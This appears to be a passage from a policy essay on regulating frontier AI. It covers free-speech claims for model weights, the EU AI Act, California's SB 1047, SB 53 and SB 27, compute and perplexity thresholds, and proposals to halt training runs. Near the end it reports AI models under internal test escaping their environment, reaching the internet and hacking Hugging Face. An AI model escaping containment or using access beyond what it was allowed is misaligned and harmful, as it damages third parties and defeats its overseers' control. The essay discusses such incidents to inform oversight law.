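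Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's answers are not its developer's speech, because a chatbot can produce countless opinions its developer never considered or endorsed. Salib also argues that they are not the speech of the user who asked the question, but accepts that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government restricts a tool people use to speak. On this view, a ban on a popular chatbot could burden its users' speech even if neither its weights nor its answers are themselves speech.

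Other lawyers think weights deserve full protection. Another *Lawfare* essay argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and use the least restrictive means available. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Training a model on people's writing does not show that its weights express anything to anyone. But researchers study open weights and publish altered versions to test ideas about how models work, which resembles Bernstein's use of Snuffle. A court might protect that activity while letting the government restrict a model with proven dangerous abilities.

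Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for the courts to decide. If a court later ruled that weights are speech, such a system would have a much better chance of surviving than the encryption rules did.

The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must promptly go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. The *Bernstein* majority objected that the encryption rules had no similar protections. The order to Anthropic would fail the same test, although it concerned access rather than publication. It applied "until further notice", Lutnick did not say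 what would end it, and a customer had to start the lawsuit.

These protections would be harder to apply to weights than to films. Officials can watch a film in two hours but may need weeks to test a model for dangerous abilities. A mistake would also matter more, because a cinema can stop showing a film but nobody can withdraw published weights. If the law allowed publication whenever officials missed the deadline, a dangerous model could be released permanently. If it forbade publication in that case, officials could block a model by doing nothing. One possible compromise is to let a judge extend the deadline when officials show specific evidence of danger.

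## Do laws on frontier AI developers regulate the technology or its use?

Export controls apply only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also put duties on companies simply because they train very capable models. Whether these laws apply depends mostly on the technology or the company, but few of the duties specify how to build a model.

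### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and classes other uses as high-risk, including sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The classification depends on the purpose for which a company supplies a system, so similar software could be high-risk in a hiring department and almost unregulated in a video game.

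The part of the act that regulates AI by its use contains the act's most detailed engineering requirements. A system for a high-risk use must log events automatically while it runs, and its maker must build it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The maker must also check the quality of the training data and, before selling the system, assess whether it complies.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on the technology rather than its use. All developers of such models have to publish a summary of their training data, and most have to write technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than the figure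 suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but the act mostly lets developers choose the safeguards.

The model rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's 2026 amendments moved them to December 2027. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as toys and lifts, they will apply from August 2028. Although the law originally focused on uses, its model rules will have been in force for more than two years before most of its duties on high-risk uses apply.

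### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown requirement was a design mandate, like CALEA's. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

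Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for two main reasons. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. The second objection is close to Perault's argument for regulating uses.

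A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. Its duties were much lighter, which probably mattered more to him than the trigger. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, but the company chooses the tests and safeguards.

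California's law lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasoning and allows the state to check it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, and legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules. The approach works only if the state checks the disclosures effectively, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate what companies tell it.

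New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

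| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Does it dictate design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol before training, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, no unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes, a shutdown capability |
| SB 53, California (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report incidents within 15 days | No |
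| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315, Illinois (January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules (August 2025) | Developers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Only in general terms |

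California has also created a market for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent bodies to assess AI systems, and a court may consider such an assessment if someone sues the developer. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

### Why training compute became the trigger

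Legislators needed a way to identify risky models before anyone used them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute suited this purpose because larger training runs had been producing more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can partly check it from the number of chips and the time they ran. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford enormous runs. The paper treats the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and recommends that regulators update it and combine it with other measures.

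The filter has since become much less reliable. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than California's threshold of 10^26.

California's method of counting operations does not explain the shortfall. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers, now uses a good deal of computing power. Anthropic's figures also include this stage, as people noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there pointed out that the word "most" does not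 rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26 operations.

If even one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and with its revenue it must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a public report only for each new *frontier* model, so a highly capable Claude model below the threshold could come out without one. (Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway.)

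The European Union's act counts more computing power than California's law because it includes what a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which has become an important ingredient. A model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train on text that took another 4 × 10^24 to generate would exceed the EU's threshold, but would fall below that same threshold if the operations were counted California's way. Neither law counts the failed experiments that lead a company to a more efficient method, although such discoveries are much of the reason good models now need fewer operations.

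Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that developers can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer. A law that counts only the computing power used in training leaves this out.

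A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover only about 15 new models a year. But companies usually keep their totals secret, so a developer might not know whether a moving threshold covered it.

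Legislators who raise the training-compute threshold to exclude ordinary models will therefore miss efficient ones like Claude, but lowering it would cover developers who are nowhere near the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, prefers the lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June and McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as the size of its training run.

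### Testing the model, or choosing the company

A law could use capability tests to decide which models it covers. These tests measure danger more directly than the number of operations used in training, so the law would also cover a small model that could help design a pathogen. But nobody can test a model before training it, so the results would come too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

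Test results also depend on how the tester runs the model. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A developer could therefore stay below a legal limit by stopping the test early. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify the computing power, tools and tasks, then revise them all as models improved. Ho and colleagues partly address this problem with a statistical method that puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that old tests remain comparable with new ones.

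Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate the largest developers as companies. A company's research spending changes more slowly than its models, appears in its accounts, and covers everything it does with them. SB 53's revenue test is a partial step in this direction, though a company must first train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The approach would miss a small company with an exceptional model. DeepSeek's rise suggests this could happen, but few companies stay small for long after producing a leading model.

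OpenAI has proposed a measure of the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and its *perplexity* follows from the loss:

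perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

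This would be an unusually pure technology rule, because it would restrict a property of the model regardless of how anyone used it. For now it is a proposal for voluntary commitments.

Kaplan welcomes the disclosure but objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Anthropic uses. If the law capped only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI would not be comparable to the same score at Anthropic.

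In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did across the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the developers of these models were under no cap, and developers who were would probably work harder on everything other than pretraining.

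The measure is also easy to cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weak. They still support perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme. OpenAI's plan might be useful as a rough warning of a coming jump in ability, but the plan would need someone outside the company to check the numbers, and The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays don't name anyone to do this.

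### Power to stop training

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, published rival plans for outside testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares who could stop a release under each plan. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could examine a model but not block it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

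Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for federal legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human direction.
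- The government would help set the pace of the frontier and could block a risky training run.

One of the speed limits would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because it would let authoritarian states get ahead.

Blocking a training run would regulate the technology much more heavily than any rule now in force for American developers. SB 53 requires a company to describe its precautions, whereas under Amodei's plan an official could judge those precautions inadequate and stop training before the model existed. The official would have to predict what the finished model could do, and would probably rely on the developer's forecasts.

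California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include state safety standards, independent testing throughout training, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom now supports a stronger version of the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024.

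On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that would regulate frontier AI developers. AB 1 would put independent evaluators inside companies and lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). SB 27, examined in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), would limit the share of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier research. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model above 10^25 operations. The bill does not yet set the share.

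A draft federal law could override much of this state regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft would divide authority according to whether a law regulates the technology or its use, with the federal government taking over development while states could still regulate many uses.

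### Who would benefit

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. He argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers and help rich ones, because it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations he associates with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

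The concern about small developers is partly justified. Performing 10^25 operations on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. More efficient algorithms would also let them build better models for the same money, but a model that cost $14 million in 2028 would probably be well behind the frontier.

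McCandlish replies that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. Kaplan's disclosure supports this and casts doubt on whether 10^27 describes the frontier. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that the California bills would restrict the leading companies but not most others. A company seeking an advantage over start-ups would be unlikely to ask for a limit on its own research.

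These replies don't settle the matter, since a rule can cost a large company more in total and still hurt a small one more in proportion to its size. The details of what triggers the rule matter more than Anthropic's motives. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some ideas in an earlier draft bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". A spending condition like SB 27's would set that limit and answer most of the objection about start-ups. It would help less with a mid-sized rival that had just passed the spending threshold and had fewer lawyers than Google.

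### Harm before there is a customer

The best case for regulating the use of AI is that training keeps getting cheaper. If a dangerous ability takes a sixth as much computing power each year as the year before, more and more people will be able to train a model that has it, and a law for the largest developers will cover a shrinking share of them. A law against fraud or computer intrusion applies no matter who trained the model or how many operations the training took. The same is true of rules for particular settings. A hospital, for example, should have to check a diagnostic system whether it came from Google or from a student.

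But rules on use depend on someone using the technology, and some of the most serious incidents so far have involved no user. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. No customer had asked for the attack on Hugging Face. The main American law on computer intrusion punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the models to do so.

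Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence, and the risk of paying damages gives developers some reason to be careful. This deterrent works only if the victim can find out who was responsible. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, though no rule in California required it to.

SB 53 did not cover the incident, for several reasons that legislators may want to consider separately. McCandlish blames the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Even if the model had been large enough and already on sale, the law's definition of an incident would have been an obstacle, because it deals mainly with deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Lowering the threshold alone would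 therefore leave many similar attacks unreported.

Existing laws cover some internal activity. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The EU's AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, though a developer that plans to sell a model is expected to assess its risks during development.

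SB 27 would go furthest. For a set period after training a new model, a very large developer could sell it, test it or use it for security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. Amodei's proposed wait is similar. SB 27's rule is difficult to classify because the technology and the company's size determine whether it applies, but it restricts a use. In effect, it regulates how the developer uses the model and leaves customers free to use it from the first day.

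Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, doubt that it would work as written. Models below 10^25 operations are exempt, so a company could do its research with a small, efficient model that was better than last year's large one. It could also leave the research to a start-up that bought access to the new model, then obtain the results. Companies' reports on how they use their computing power would not need independent verification until October 2028, eighteen months after the limits began. Outsiders cannot easily see how a company uses a model inside its own data centre, which is the main practical argument for placing evaluators there.
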